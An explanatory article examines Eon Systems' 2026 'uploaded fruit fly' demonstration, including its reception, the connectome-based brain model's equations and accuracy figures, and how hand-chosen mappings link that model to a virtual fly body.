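# Eon Systems' virtual fruit fly: how it was received and what it means for brain emulation

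## What Eon Systems showed in March 2026

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up, released a video of a simulated fruit fly that walks, cleans itself and eats in a virtual world. A computer model of a fruit fly's brain supplies some of the commands that move the simulated body. Michael Andregg, the company's chief executive, wrote on X, "We've uploaded a fruit fly". The news reached millions of people within days, and neuroscientists soon objected that Eon had not uploaded a fly. The dispute concerns both Eon's software and the older idea that a close enough copy of a brain, running on a computer, would behave like the original.

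### Neurons, connectomes and emulation

Neuroscientists have studied the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* for decades because its brain is small enough to study as a whole but still supports learning, navigation and courtship. Its neurons are cells that send signals to one another across junctions called synapses. A signal can excite the receiving neuron, making it more likely to fire a pulse of its own, or inhibit it, making it less likely to fire.

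A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that join them. To make one, researchers cut preserved tissue into thousands of thin sections, image them with an electron microscope and trace each neuron from section to section. In October 2024 the FlyWire project published the connectome of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. According to the McGovern Institute, a brain research centre at MIT, mapping this poppy-seed-sized brain took hundreds of scientists six years, even with AI tools and proofreaders around the world.

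FlyWire's map covers the brain but not the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord, where roughly 15,000 neurons turn commands from the brain into coordinated movement. A map with both parts became widely known only after Eon's video. In September 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presented MaleCNS, a connectome of a male fly's brain and nerve cord with about 166,700 neurons.

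A whole-brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a brain's behaviour by reproducing the internal processes that cause it, which a wiring map alone cannot do. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) is an early roadmap for building one. The term "emulation" comes from computing, and *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, explains it with a games console. An emulator on a laptop recreates the console's processor, memory and graphics hardware, so a game runs on it as it would on the original machine. A weather simulation uses much coarser approximations, so it can give a fair forecast for next week but goes wrong further out.

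Another LessWrong essay, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, divides brain emulation into two problems. One is scanning the particular brain to learn which neurons connect to which and how strongly. The other is finding out how the parts work, so that the model's neurons respond to their inputs as real ones do. Scanning is further along. About three months before Eon's video, the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, wrote that nobody had a validated working model of any brain, even for animals with a few hundred neurons. Others in the field were more hopeful about the data. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* says neuroscientists are at the point of collecting enough to emulate brains of under a million neurons, including the fruit fly's.

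"Upload" is a stronger term than "emulation" because an upload is supposed to carry over a particular animal or person, including their memories, and not only the wiring typical of the species.

### The video

The left side of the video shows a fly walking around a sandpit with banana slices in it. On the right, a cloud of dots in the shape of a fly's brain flickers above the caption "simultaneous brain emulation". The fly heads for the fruit, stops on the way to rub itself with its forelegs, then walks on and begins to eat. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), a technical post that followed the video, explains that the fly finds its food by invisible taste cues, that the banana slices are decoration, and that the fly stops to groom because imaginary dust has built up on it.

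The flickering dots show a separate model of the fly's visual system, according to the Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*. Most viewers would take them for the activity that is moving the legs, but Eon itself described the visual activity as somewhat "decorative" because it had no substantial influence on what the fly did.

Eon built the fly largely from parts that scientists had already published:

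- the FlyWire connectome;
- a model of the whole brain by Philip Shiu and colleagues, which appeared in *Nature* in 2024 (Shiu works at Eon);
- a model of the fly's visual system by Janne Lappalainen and colleagues, also from 2024;
- NeuroMechFly v2, a virtual fly body that Pavan Ramdya's group made at the Swiss university EPFL and that, as EPFL's *Simulating how fruit flies see, smell, and navigate* describes, can also sense sights and smells;
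- MuJoCo, a general-purpose program for simulating physics, in which the body moves.

Eon added the connection between the brain model and the body, joining them in a closed loop in which the model's actions change what it senses next. Outsiders could not inspect this connection when The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* appeared. Eon had put code for the brain model online, but that model dated from the 2024 paper, and the company had not released the link from brain to body.

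### From "uploaded" to "work-in-progress"

Alex Wissner-Gross, a physicist who co-founded Eon, was the first to post the clip. He posted it on X at 09:41 UTC on 7 March 2026, a time encoded in the number in the post's web address, which *Eon Systems Demonstrates Full Brain Emulation Controlling a Simulated Body* (2026) gives. Andregg's post followed about one day later, though some later accounts put the gap at a couple of days. Wissner-Gross also published an essay, "The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload", in his Substack newsletter. By the morning of 8 March, Clark (2026) had quoted the essay to a mailing list in *The First whole-brain emulation*.

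Wissner-Gross presented the video as what Eon believed to be the "world's first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors", as quoted in Al Bawaba's *'Humans are next'* (2026). The qualifiers matter because Shiu's model had already simulated feeding and grooming without a body, and other groups had already made virtual flies walk without a connectome. In a passage that Human Progress reprinted, Wissner-Gross credited the work Eon had borrowed, naming Shiu's model (which he called 95% accurate at predicting motor behaviour), NeuroMechFly, and research on how flies coordinate their body parts when they groom.

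Andregg went further in a thread on 8 March, which Eon republished as *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026). He called the fly "in our view, a real uploaded animal" and credited it with "91% behavior accuracy". He thought it "crazy that this worked" with only a map of the connections between neurons, the strength of each connection estimated from its number of synapses, a record of which neurons excite and which inhibit, and a very simple model of the single neuron. He argued that getting so much behaviour from so little biological detail meant the wiring itself holds a great deal of the information, and he took this as good news for full emulation.

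The same thread contains two admissions that are hard to reconcile with its first line. FlyWire's scientists had not scanned the fly's body, so Eon could not trace the wiring out to the motor neurons. The team instead took brain signals known to accompany certain movements and connected those to the virtual body. The simulated neurons also lack plasticity, meaning that their synapses don't change with experience, as learning requires. Andregg wrote that the fly therefore "cannot form long-term memories". Real flies can form them, so this gap alone would keep the simulation from being an "upload" in the ordinary sense of the word.

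On 9 March Wissner-Gross told the technology talk show TBPN that the demonstration had begun as a side project and that the response had surprised the team, according to TBPN Digest's *Dr. Alex Wissner-Gross on the first multi-behavior fruit fly brain upload* (2026). He compared the demonstration to level one or two on the scale engineers use for self-driving cars, where the driver still does most of the driving.

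Eon's technical post followed on 10 March. It credits five people with the work (Scott Harris, Aarav Sinha, Viktor Toth, Alexis Pomares and Shiu), describes the fly as "very much a work-in-progress" and an "integration effort", and nowhere calls it an upload. On several points it is hard to square with Wissner-Gross's essay, which Tangermann, in *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*, quoted at length for the news site Futurism:

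| Wissner-Gross's essay | Eon's technical post, 10 March |
|---|---|
| The video shows "a copy of a biological brain" | The neurons are simplified, and hunger, arousal, hormones and learning are largely missing |
| It is "not a reinforcement learning policy mimicking biology" | The fly walks by means of controllers that learned to imitate real flies' walking |
| The behaviours are "driven by the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics" | A small number of brain outputs steer the body, through links that the team set by hand |
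| For the mouse, the question becomes one "of scale, not of kind" | The results do not yet prove that structure alone can yield the fly's full range of behaviour |

Wissner-Gross's sentence about reinforcement learning (training by trial and error to earn a reward) is defensible if it refers to the brain model, whose connections come from a scan of a real fly. It is misleading as a description of the video, because the leg movements that viewers found lifelike come from trained software. His remark about the mouse is even weaker, because it depends on the fly being finished, and Eon's own engineers listed the ways in which it was not.

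Andregg told The Verge (*No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer*, 2026) that he stood by the claim, and that he and his collaborators thought the fly was conscious "in a limited sense". He also called it a "minimum viable product", a start-up term for the most basic version of a product that can be put before users. When the reporter relayed experts' criticism, he conceded that the fly "isn't a perfect replica" and said that uploading comes in levels. Shiu, whose brain model the fly runs on, was more willing to stop calling it an upload. A few weeks after the video, he agreed in an interview with The Transmitter (*'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*) that this was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and said he might prefer "digital twin" or "embodied model". He added that the company had partly intended to present the work as exciting and no longer science fiction.

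### The company and its plans

Eon is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a social purpose. The fly may have begun as a side project, but Eon had been working toward it for months. Early in 2025 the company approached Bing Wen Brunton and John Tuthill, who study fly movement at the University of Washington, about a collaboration, which never happened. In August it advertised for someone to create embodied *Drosophila* (Eon Systems, *Computational Neuroscientist*, 2025). Brunton told The Transmitter that she saw a poster on the virtual fly at that year's Society for Neuroscience conference.

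Eon Systems plans to emulate a mouse next, and then a human. In a July 2025 job advertisement, *Scientist/Senior Scientist* (2025), the company promised a fully emulated mouse "within the next two years". In March 2026 the goal was still two years away. A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, some 500 times as many as a fly's, and nobody has mapped a whole one. Princeton University (2025) reported on a map of one cubic millimetre of mouse brain with over half a billion connections, ten times as many as FlyWire found in the entire fly brain. The McGovern Institute cites estimates that the complete mouse connectome will take another 10 to 15 years, and scanning is only half of the problem. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation a few decades away, while Wissner-Gross spoke on TBPN of minds moving to the cloud in five to ten years.

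Andregg gave three reasons for pursuing brain emulation. He said it would help people understand the brain and treat its diseases, uncover the "intelligence algorithms" that evolution has produced, and allow people to upload themselves. An uploaded person, he said, could run faster than real time and so keep up with superintelligent machines, while retaining human values, memories and relationships. He contrasted this with a future in which a few laboratories build opaque AI systems and everyone else hopes for the best.

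The advisers listed on Eon Systems' home page include the geneticist George Church, the neuroscientist Konrad Körding, the economist Robin Hanson, and the physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram. They also include Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, and Stephen Larson of OpenWorm, a long-running project to simulate a worm with 302 neurons. Andregg thanked several of them at the end of his thread, but none is among the five people the technical post credits with building the fly.

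Eon had earlier raised a $3.5 million seed round led by Protocol Labs, with participation from Untapped Ventures. By the time of the TBPN interview, two days after the clip appeared, the company was starting to raise more for the mouse and human work.

### Two questions

Andregg's thread moves in a few paragraphs from a fly in a sandpit to the survival of human values among superintelligent machines, and it raises two separate questions. The first is what this demonstration shows. That depends on how much of the behaviour comes from the brain model, how much comes from the virtual body, and whether the video would look any different with another brain controlling the body. People with access to the code can settle this by experiment.

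The other question is what a working insect emulation would show, meaning one whose inner activity matched a living fly's and which responded to new situations as that fly would. It might help engineers build general AI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work people can do, or make advanced AI safer, or do neither. Eon's video cannot settle this. A real insect emulation could still be a great achievement even if the virtual fly's behavior turns out to come almost entirely from its body software. But building a perfect fly would not be enough to establish the claims about AI, which would need separate arguments.

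## The brain model and what its accuracy figures measure

The best-tested part of Eon's fly is its brain model, which is more than a year older than the video. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues described the model in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024) and compared its predictions with experiments on living flies. The accuracy figures that circulated with the video, 91% and 95%, both seem to come from those comparisons. At the time, the model produced only a record of which neurons fired and how often.

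### How the model works

Real neurons differ in their shape, their chemistry and how easily they fire. Shiu and colleagues left out nearly all of this and gave every neuron the same leaky integrate-and-fire model. Each model neuron adds up its inputs as a voltage, which leaks away over time. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a pulse, or "spike", and returns to its resting voltage.

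Two equations describe each neuron. Here v is the neuron's voltage, v₀ is its resting voltage and g is the input it is currently receiving:

dv/dt = (g − (v − v₀)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

The first equation moves the voltage toward v₀ + g, and the second makes the input g decay. When an upstream neuron fires, g changes by an amount w after a short delay. This weight w is the number of synapses from the upstream neuron to the downstream one multiplied by 0.275 mV, and it is positive if the upstream neuron is excitatory and negative if it is inhibitory. The model uses the connectome only to set these weights.

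| Constant | Value |
|---|---|
| Resting voltage (v₀), also the voltage after a spike | −52 mV |
| Threshold for firing | −45 mV |
| Time constant of the voltage (T) | 20 ms |
| Time constant of the input (τ) | 5 ms |
| Delay between a spike and its effect downstream | 1.8 ms |
| Pause after a spike, when the neuron ignores input | 2.2 ms |
| Weight of one synapse | 0.275 mV |

The plus and minus signs come from a machine-learning classifier that uses microscope images of a synapse to predict which neurotransmitter (chemical messenger) the synapse releases. The classifier is right for about 94% of neurons. Shiu and colleagues treated acetylcholine as excitatory and GABA and glutamate as inhibitory. They also treated the 7% or so of neurons that release dopamine, serotonin or octopamine as excitatory, which is a crude approximation. Treating glutamate as inhibitory is the riskiest choice,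 because glutamate can excite or inhibit in flies and about 24% of the neurons use it. When the team made it excitatory instead, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model.

The team took every constant in the table from earlier work on flies except the last, the weight of one synapse, which was the model's only free parameter. They set it so that stimulating the fly's sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second would drive a feeding neuron called MN9 to roughly 80% of its maximum firing rate. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, describes this weight as a single global constant fitted by trial and error, and puts the approach under the heading "YOLO sims".

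The model's neurons also don't fire until the experimenter stimulates some of them, whereas many neurons in a living brain are active all the time.

### How much input makes a neuron fire

A resting neuron has to rise by 7 mV, from −52 to −45, before it fires. This takes more than 26 synapses acting together, even though 26 weights of 0.275 mV add up to just over 7 mV. The model's code, which SONATA Extension's *Describing Brian 2 Models with SONATA* reproduces, adds each weight to g instead of directly to the voltage, and g starts to decay before the voltage has risen by the same amount.

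Suppose that N synapses all act on a resting neuron at the same moment. Then g jumps to 0.275 × N, and solving the two equations gives the rise in voltage after t milliseconds:

v − v₀ = (0.275 × N / 3) × (e^(−t/20) − e^(−t/5))

The voltage response peaks after about 9 ms, at 0.157 times the initial jump in g. One synapse therefore raises the voltage by about 0.043 mV, so it takes about 162 simultaneous synaptic inputs to make a resting neuron fire.

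Very few pairs of neurons share that many synapses. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*, put the average connection at 12.6 synapses, leaving out connections with fewer than five. At that size, about 13 upstream neurons would have to fire together to bring a neuron to threshold. Inputs also add up over time, so fewer synapses can be enough if they are activated repeatedly. A steady 5,100 or so synaptic inputs a second is enough on average, which 51 synapses would supply if their upstream neurons all fired at 100 Hz.

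### Why the neuron counts differ

Sources give the size of the brain model as more than 125,000 neurons, 127,400 or about 140,000. Shiu and colleagues simulated 127,400, every neuron that FlyWire's proofreaders had finished in the release the team used. The older figure of more than 125,000 appears in the preprint, *A leaky integrate-and-fire computational model based on the connectome*, which describes the connectome as still "forthcoming". The team kept that figure in the abstract of the published paper.

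The proofreaders kept working, and their October 2024 map has 139,255 neurons, which FlyWire rounds to 140K on its website. Eon Systems describes Shiu's model as having "approximately 140,000" neurons, but the published tests all used the version with 127,400.

People also confuse the model's connections with the map's synapses. The map has about 50 million synapses, while the model has 14,687,178 connections, because the model merges all the synapses from one neuron to another into a single weight.

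### Sugar and the proboscis

When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the folding tube it eats with. The motor neuron MN9 lifts the rostrum, the largest segment of the proboscis. FlyWire's brain map includes the whole route from sugar sensor to motor neuron, so feeding is a good test for a model without a nerve cord.

Shiu and colleagues stimulated the sugar-sensing neurons on one side of the head at rates from 10 to 200 Hz. They ran each experiment 30 times, simulating one second each time. MN9 fired more as the stimulation rate rose. The MN9 on the opposite side fired more strongly than the one on the same side, which fits the way real flies curve the proboscis toward food. Only 45 neurons responded to the weakest stimulation and 455 to the strongest, less than 0.4% of the model. Wang, Theilman and colleagues repeated the sugar experiment on Intel's brain-inspired chips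 in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025), and again only a few hundred neurons were active.

To check that the wiring mattered, the team randomly shuffled the connection weights across the brain. Sugar stimulation at 100 Hz activated MN9 in 100% of runs with the real weights, but in only 1 of 100 runs with shuffled weights.

The gap is huge, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The team chose the model's free parameter so that sugar stimulation at 100 Hz would drive MN9 in the real network, so the 100% was close to guaranteed. They didn't retune the parameter for the shuffled networks. The shuffle also preserved only the overall distribution of weights, so it changed how much input each neuron received as well as where that input came from.

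*When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (Liu, 2026) examines this kind of bias. Liu proves that if modellers pick settings because the real wiring scores well with them, the real wiring will tend to look better than the alternative even when wiring makes no difference. This bias can reverse a conclusion. In Liu's model of the mushroom body, a part of the fly's brain that learns about smells, one set of real connections beat a shuffled version by 9 percentage points with settings that suited the real wiring, but lost by 9 points when Liu allowed only settings consistent with measurements from flies. Other advantages of the real wiring held up under every method of comparison. Liu did not rerun the sugar experiment.

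*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) provides a better control for the sugar circuit. Its model uses another female fly's connectome and keeps all of Shiu's constants. The control is a rewired network in which every neuron has the same number of connections, with the same signs, but new partners. Sugar stimulation at 200 Hz made MN9 fire 1.9 times a second with the real wiring and never with the rewired version. Adding bitter stimulation at 200 Hz cut the response almost to zero, as it does in living flies. Nobody had tuned the constants on this second fly, so this is more convincing evidence that the response depends partly on the feeding circuit's specific wiring.

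The response was weak, though. At 100 Hz, the rate Shiu and colleagues had used to set their free parameter, MN9 stayed silent. It also stayed silent when Minnick and colleagues stimulated the water-sensing neurons, which activate MN9 in Shiu's version. A plausible reason is that the second connectome has fewer recorded synapses (35.7 million for the brain and nerve cord together), so the same 0.275 mV per synapse adds up to less. Shiu's team had seen a similar effect when they cut the free parameter by 30%, which made the water neurons significantly worse at activating MN9.

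### Predictions about other neurons

Shiu and colleagues also tested whether the model could identify the neurons between the sugar-sensing neurons and MN9. Earlier experiments had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can trigger proboscis extension. In the model, all ten responded to sugar, and eight activated MN9 when stimulated directly. Five of the ten are also necessary for normal feeding on sugar, meaning that flies extend the proboscis less without them. The model did less well on this measure, with silencing reducing MN9's firing by more than 20%, the team's cut-off, for only three of the five. Silencing a fourth had a smaller but statistically significant effect.

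Tests with water gave similar results. The team silenced six neurons that the model predicted were necessary for drinking, and in five of the six cases flies extended the proboscis to water less often. Of five neurons that the model predicted were responsive but unnecessary, four proved unnecessary.

Some of the model's most impressive results were not known beforehand. Earlier work had suggested that a class of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to low concentrations of salt. In the model, these neurons suppressed MN9, though not enough to overcome a strong sugar signal. Shiu and colleagues then tested flies genetically modified so that light would switch on their Ir94e neurons. The flies extended their proboscis less often to weak sugar water but still extended it to strong sugar water. Bitter-sensing neurons blocked the response to both, as the model had also predicted.

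The model also did well on a second circuit, which makes a fly clean its antennae. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect directly to a grooming neuron called aBN1, one group with 103 synapses and the other with 78. In the simulation, only the group with 103 synapses robustly activated aBN1, and recordings from living flies showed the same result. The simulation suggested that three inhibitory neurons cancel the other group's signal, but the team had not yet tested this in flies. This is stronger evidence for the model than the sugar result, because the synapse counts alone would lead one to expect both groups to activate aBN1, and because the team had set the free parameter using a different circuit.

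### The screen of 106 cell types

The largest test covered 106 cell types in the feeding region of the fly's brain. Researchers can switch on 138 types there one at a time, using a collection of genetically modified flies, and the team found 106 of them in FlyWire's map. They stimulated each type in the model at 50 Hz and noted whether MN9 fired at all. They then used light to switch on the same type in ten living flies, without knowing which type it was, and noted whether the rostrum lifted.

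| | Rostrum lifted in living flies | Rostrum did not lift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MN9 fired in the model | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| MN9 stayed silent in the model | 4 | 91 | 95 |
| Total | 14 | 92 | 106 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 cell types, or 95%. However, 92 of the types do not cause the rostrum to lift, so someone who answered "no" every time would be right about 87% of them. The model's 71% success rate on the types that do cause the movement (10 of 14) is more informative.

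Overall accuracy also changes little when the model finds far fewer of the cell types that matter. When the team stimulated the cell types at only 10 Hz, the model flagged six, five of them correctly. It missed nine of the 14 types that matter but still classified 96 of 106 (91%) correctly. The model produced five more false alarms at 200 Hz than at 50 Hz.

The result at 50 Hz is still remarkable for a simulation with identical neurons and one free parameter. Of the 11 cell types the model picked, ten lift the rostrum, whereas a random pick of 11 would include one or two that do. The result depends on the assumption that glutamate is inhibitory. When the team made it excitatory, the false-alarm rate rose from 1% to 16%.

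### Phantom and Usnea

Shiu and colleagues offer explanations for several of the model's failures. Stimulating a cell type called Phantom makes living flies extend the proboscis, but in the model it has no effect on MN9. Phantom is probably inhibitory. It connects strongly to another inhibitory type, Scapula, which in turn connects to Roundup, an excitatory type just upstream of MN9. The team guesses that Scapula normally inhibits Roundup in the living fly, and that Phantom lifts that inhibition by silencing Scapula. The model can't reproduce this because its neurons are silent at rest, so Scapula has no activity for Phantom to suppress. The model also failed on Tentacular, another apparently inhibitory type, in the same screen.

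Simply adding background activity to the neurons may not fix this. When Minnick and colleagues added random input to every neuron in their own model, even the lowest rate they used, 2 Hz, reduced MN9's response to sugar from 1.9 Hz to 0.35 Hz, too weak to pass the threshold they had set in advance. A realistic resting state would probably need different levels of activity in different neurons, and the connectome does not record those levels.

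The model's prediction for Usnea fails for a different reason. Activating Usnea in living flies triggers proboscis extension and silencing it reduces feeding, but the model reproduces neither effect. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea works through neuropeptides, signalling molecules that can act more slowly and over longer distances than ordinary neurotransmitters. To test this, they suppressed in Usnea alone the gene *Amontillado*, which neurons need to process neuropeptides. The flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced. This supports the explanation and means that a better value for the free parameter would not have corrected the prediction, since the model does not include neuropeptides.

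The authors expected the model to perform poorly on circuits that rely heavily on constant inhibition or on chemical signals outside synapses. They also warned that its absolute firing rates were unlikely to be accurate, and preferred to compare broad differences between conditions.

### Where 91% and 95% come from

Andregg did not say what he had measured, or how, to get "91% behavior accuracy". Eon Systems' technical post does not define the figure either, and gives no accuracy figure for the virtual fly.

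The likely source is a sentence near the end of Shiu's paper. The team checked 164 of the model's predictions against experiments, and 91% were consistent with the results. The screen supplied 106 of the 164, so its many correct negatives strongly affect the overall figure. The team reported 84% accuracy without the screen. Those percentages fit 101 correct predictions from the screen and 49 of the other 58, for a total of 150 out of 164.

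The same paper contains another 91% figure, since 10 of the 11 cell types that the model flagged at 50 Hz did lift the rostrum. Andregg may have meant this figure, but more likely meant the overall tally.

The accuracy figure is fairly robust. When Shiu and colleagues raised and lowered the free parameter by 30%, adjusting the sensory stimulation to compensate, accuracy fell only to 88% and 85%. But "behavior accuracy" is a poor name for it. Some of the 164 predictions are about whether a particular neuron responds to a taste, which isn't behaviour, and most of the rest are about a single movement of the proboscis.

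The 95% that Wissner-Gross gave for Shiu's model, in the passage Human Progress reprinted, matches the 101 of 106 in the screen, although "motor behavior" overstates what the screen measured, which was whether the rostrum lifts. He attached the number to the 2024 model and said that the model had no body. Futurism reported it as 95% accuracy at predicting the motor behaviour "of the simulated fly", which did not exist in 2024.

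Neither number measures how closely the fly in the video behaves like a real one. That would require comparing how real and virtual flies turn, when they stop and how long they groom in similar arenas, and Eon has published no such comparison. The 2024 tests covered feeding and antennal grooming, but only as far as the firing of neurons such as MN9. Those parts of the video therefore start from brain activity that Shiu's team had checked against living flies. The tests did not cover walking, which takes up much of the video, though another group used the model to identify neurons that make a walking fly stop. No published accuracy figure covers the virtual body or the software that controls it.

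## How the brain model steers the virtual body

The brain model outputs a record of spikes, but a virtual body needs instructions for its joints. Eon's connecting software turns events in the virtual world into activity in sensory neurons, and it turns the activity of a few output neurons into commands such as "walk" or "turn left". Body controllers, which are programs that each already contain a complete movement such as walking, then carry out the commands.

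### The 15-millisecond loop

Eon Systems describes a cycle of four steps:

1. An event in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activates the sensory neurons that the team has assigned to it.
2. The brain model runs for 15 ms, and activity spreads through the connectome.
3. The software reads the activity of a few output neurons and converts it into simple commands.
4. The body controllers carry out the commands for 15 ms in the physics engine, MuJoCo. The movement changes what the fly senses, and the cycle starts again.

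The connectome affects only how activity spreads through the brain model. Hand-chosen mappings determine what goes into the model and how the software interprets its output, while the controllers and the simulated physics determine how the body moves.

Eon's team concedes that 15 ms may be too slow for some behaviours. It is also a short time for measuring a firing rate, because a neuron firing at 100 Hz produces only one or two spikes in 15 ms, and one extra spike raises the estimate by 67 Hz. The software could average over several cycles, but Eon has not explained how it measures the rate. For steering, 15 ms is quick enough by the field's standards. Wang-Chen, Stimpfling and colleagues (2024), who introduced the virtual body in *NeuroMechFly v2, simulating embodied sensorimotor control in adult Drosophila*, updated their fly's steering only every 50 ms when it followed an object or a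 smell.

### Which neurons control which movements

Commands from a fly's brain reach its nerve cord through descending neurons. A living fly has more than 1,000 of them, and Eon reads only a handful, plus a motor neuron for feeding:

| Action | Neurons that Eon reads | Their role in a living fly |
|---|---|---|
| Turning | DNa01 and DNa02 | Descending neurons that help steer a walking fly |
| Walking forward | oDN1 | A descending neuron linked to forward walking |
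| Grooming | Antennal descending neurons, including aDN1 | Activating them makes a fly clean its antennae |
| Feeding | MN9 | A motor neuron that lifts the largest segment of the proboscis |

The team has also experimented with a few other neurons, including the giant fibre, which is involved in escape. The virtual body does not yet show escape behaviour.

Good evidence supports the choice of neurons. *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila* reports recordings from DNa01 and DNa02 in walking flies. The difference in firing between the left and right cells predicted the fly's steering. Firing rate was related to turning speed differently in the two cell types. A prediction based on DNa02 overestimated large, fast turns, and one based on DNa01 underestimated them.

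How strongly each neuron should move the body is much less certain. Eon says in its post that the team chose these values, such as a descending neuron's effect on turning speed, "somewhat arbitrarily" by hand. Measurements from living flies would only partly solve this. The brain model's absolute firing rates are unlikely to be accurate, so a conversion factor that was right for a real DNa02 could be badly wrong for the simulated one.

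Eon's post cites research showing that some descending neurons recruit many others, so a real fly's command to turn or groom may involve a whole population of them. The brain model may reproduce some of that activity, but the body responds only to the few neurons that the software reads.

Feeding has the most direct link, because the motor neuron MN9 also moves the proboscis in a living fly. But Shiu and colleagues report that 16 motor neurons control the proboscis, and in their model sugar activated at least three besides MN9. The version of NeuroMechFly v2 that Wang-Chen and colleagues published had no feeding movement, so Eon presumably had to add one.

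### How the fly walks

Eon's virtual body has 87 joints, and its shape comes from an X-ray scan of a real fly. The published walking controller moves 42 of these joints, seven in each leg. To create the controller's steps, Wang-Chen and colleagues filmed a female fly walking straight along a narrow chamber and marked its joint positions by hand in 0.3 seconds of video. They extracted 16 steps and discarded seven whose end did not match their beginning closely enough. They used the remaining nine to assemble one standard step for each pair of legs.

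The controller keeps replaying these steps. Six software oscillators, one for each leg, set the timing, and links between them keep three legs on the ground while the other three swing forward. If a leg drops into a gap or hits an obstacle, built-in rules adjust its movement without using a brain model.

This machinery takes only two numbers from outside, one for the left legs and one for the right. Stimpfling and Wang-Chen explain in *Encapsulating custom code into Gym environments* that the size of each number sets the step length on that side, and its sign sets whether the legs step forward or backward. With 1.2 on the left and 0.2 on the right, the left legs take longer steps and the fly veers to the right.

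Two equations describe how a leg responds. Here d is the number for that side of the body, r is the current step size, a is the recorded angle of a joint at this point in the step, and a₀ is its angle at the start of the step:

dr/dt = 20 × (|d| − r)

joint angle = a₀ + r × (a − a₀)

The first equation, with time in seconds, makes the step size follow the command with a lag. In one 15 ms cycle, the step size covers only 1 − e^(−0.3), or about 26%, of the distance to its new value. If the command jumps for one cycle and then returns to normal, the step size therefore changes by only about a quarter of the jump. These published settings support the Carboncopies Foundation's comparison of the body model to a low-pass filter, which smooths out rapid changes. An erratic brain model could still produce a fairly steady walk.

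Eon made what it calls slight modifications to the NeuroMechFly controllers, so its exact settings may differ.

### What makes the fly set off

Eon's post does not explain why the fly starts walking. The brain model is silent at rest, so something has to stimulate it. Sugar is an unlikely trigger, since Shiu and colleagues note that sugar-sensing neurons inhibit walking, and Eon's post lists slowing down among the responses to food.

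A hobbyist ran into this problem while trying to rebuild the demonstration on a laptop. *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?* describes how the hobbyist connected Eon's public brain code to NeuroMechFly and, after about three days, had a fly that shuffled forward for five seconds. The program was directly stimulating P9, a neuron that triggers forward walking, but the hobbyist at first thought the fly was choosing to approach sugar.

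The hobbyist believes Eon does the same. This is unproven, because Eon's post never mentions P9 and the hobbyist did not have the code that ran the video. But the most likely explanation is that Eon's software also makes the fly walk, either by stimulating walking neurons or through a default setting in the controller. The brain model could still influence where the fly turns and when it slows down.

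### From dust to grooming

Grooming is a good test of Eon's approach because Shiu's team had already checked parts of the circuit against living flies. In the video, it happens in five stages:

1. Imaginary dust builds up on the fly and activates touch-sensitive neurons in its antennae. This is a hand-chosen mapping. Shiu and colleagues had stimulated 147 of these neurons at rates from 20 to 220 Hz, but Eon does not give the rate it uses, and its post names the choice of such rates as an unsolved problem.
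2. The signal crosses the brain model, where the connectome determines what happens. The touch neurons excite two types of grooming neuron, aBN1 and aBN2, which in turn excite the descending neurons aDN1 and aDN2. When Shiu and colleagues stimulated the neurons that had responded most to touch, one at a time, only four besides aDN1 itself could make aDN1 fire, and two of those had very weak effects.
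3. The software reads the antennal descending neurons and gives the command to groom. This is another hand-chosen mapping. Something must also stop the fly walking, but Eon does not explain whether activity in the brain model does this or the software simply switches controllers.
4. The forelegs brush the antennae. A body controller determines the movement. In the announcement reprinted as Human Progress' *the first multi behavior brain upload*, Wissner-Gross credits earlier work on how flies coordinate their body parts, which Eon's post identifies as a study of grooming.
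5. The fly walks on. Presumably the dust has gone and the touch neurons have fallen silent, under a rule that the team wrote for the virtual world. Eon does not specify whether the legs have to touch the antennae to remove the dust.

The hobbyist's attempt to simulate grooming shows how much depends on the fourth stage. Stimulating the antennal neurons set the front legs moving, but the movement looked little like cleaning. The hobbyist suspected a problem in the code that calculated the positions of the front legs.

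The connectome supplies the route that the signal takes from the touch neurons to the descending neurons. Nobody programmed that route into the brain model, so it is a success for the model. But the team chose both ends of the route knowing from experiments on living flies that touching the antennae leads to grooming.

The simulation also covers only a small part of how flies clean themselves, because its virtual dust acts only on the antennae. *A comprehensive mechanosensory connectome reveals a somatotopically organized neural circuit architecture* (Calle-Schuler, Santana-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) describes touch-sensitive bristles all around the head that trigger a sequence of grooming movements, each aimed at a particular place.

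### The visual model

The separate visual model by Lappalainen and colleagues covers tens of thousands of neurons, of 64 types involved in seeing motion. The team took the wiring from connectome data and trained the network on a visual task to find parameters that the wiring does not provide. Such training can involve many free parameters. Shiu and colleagues cite a task-trained network with 734, while their own model has one.

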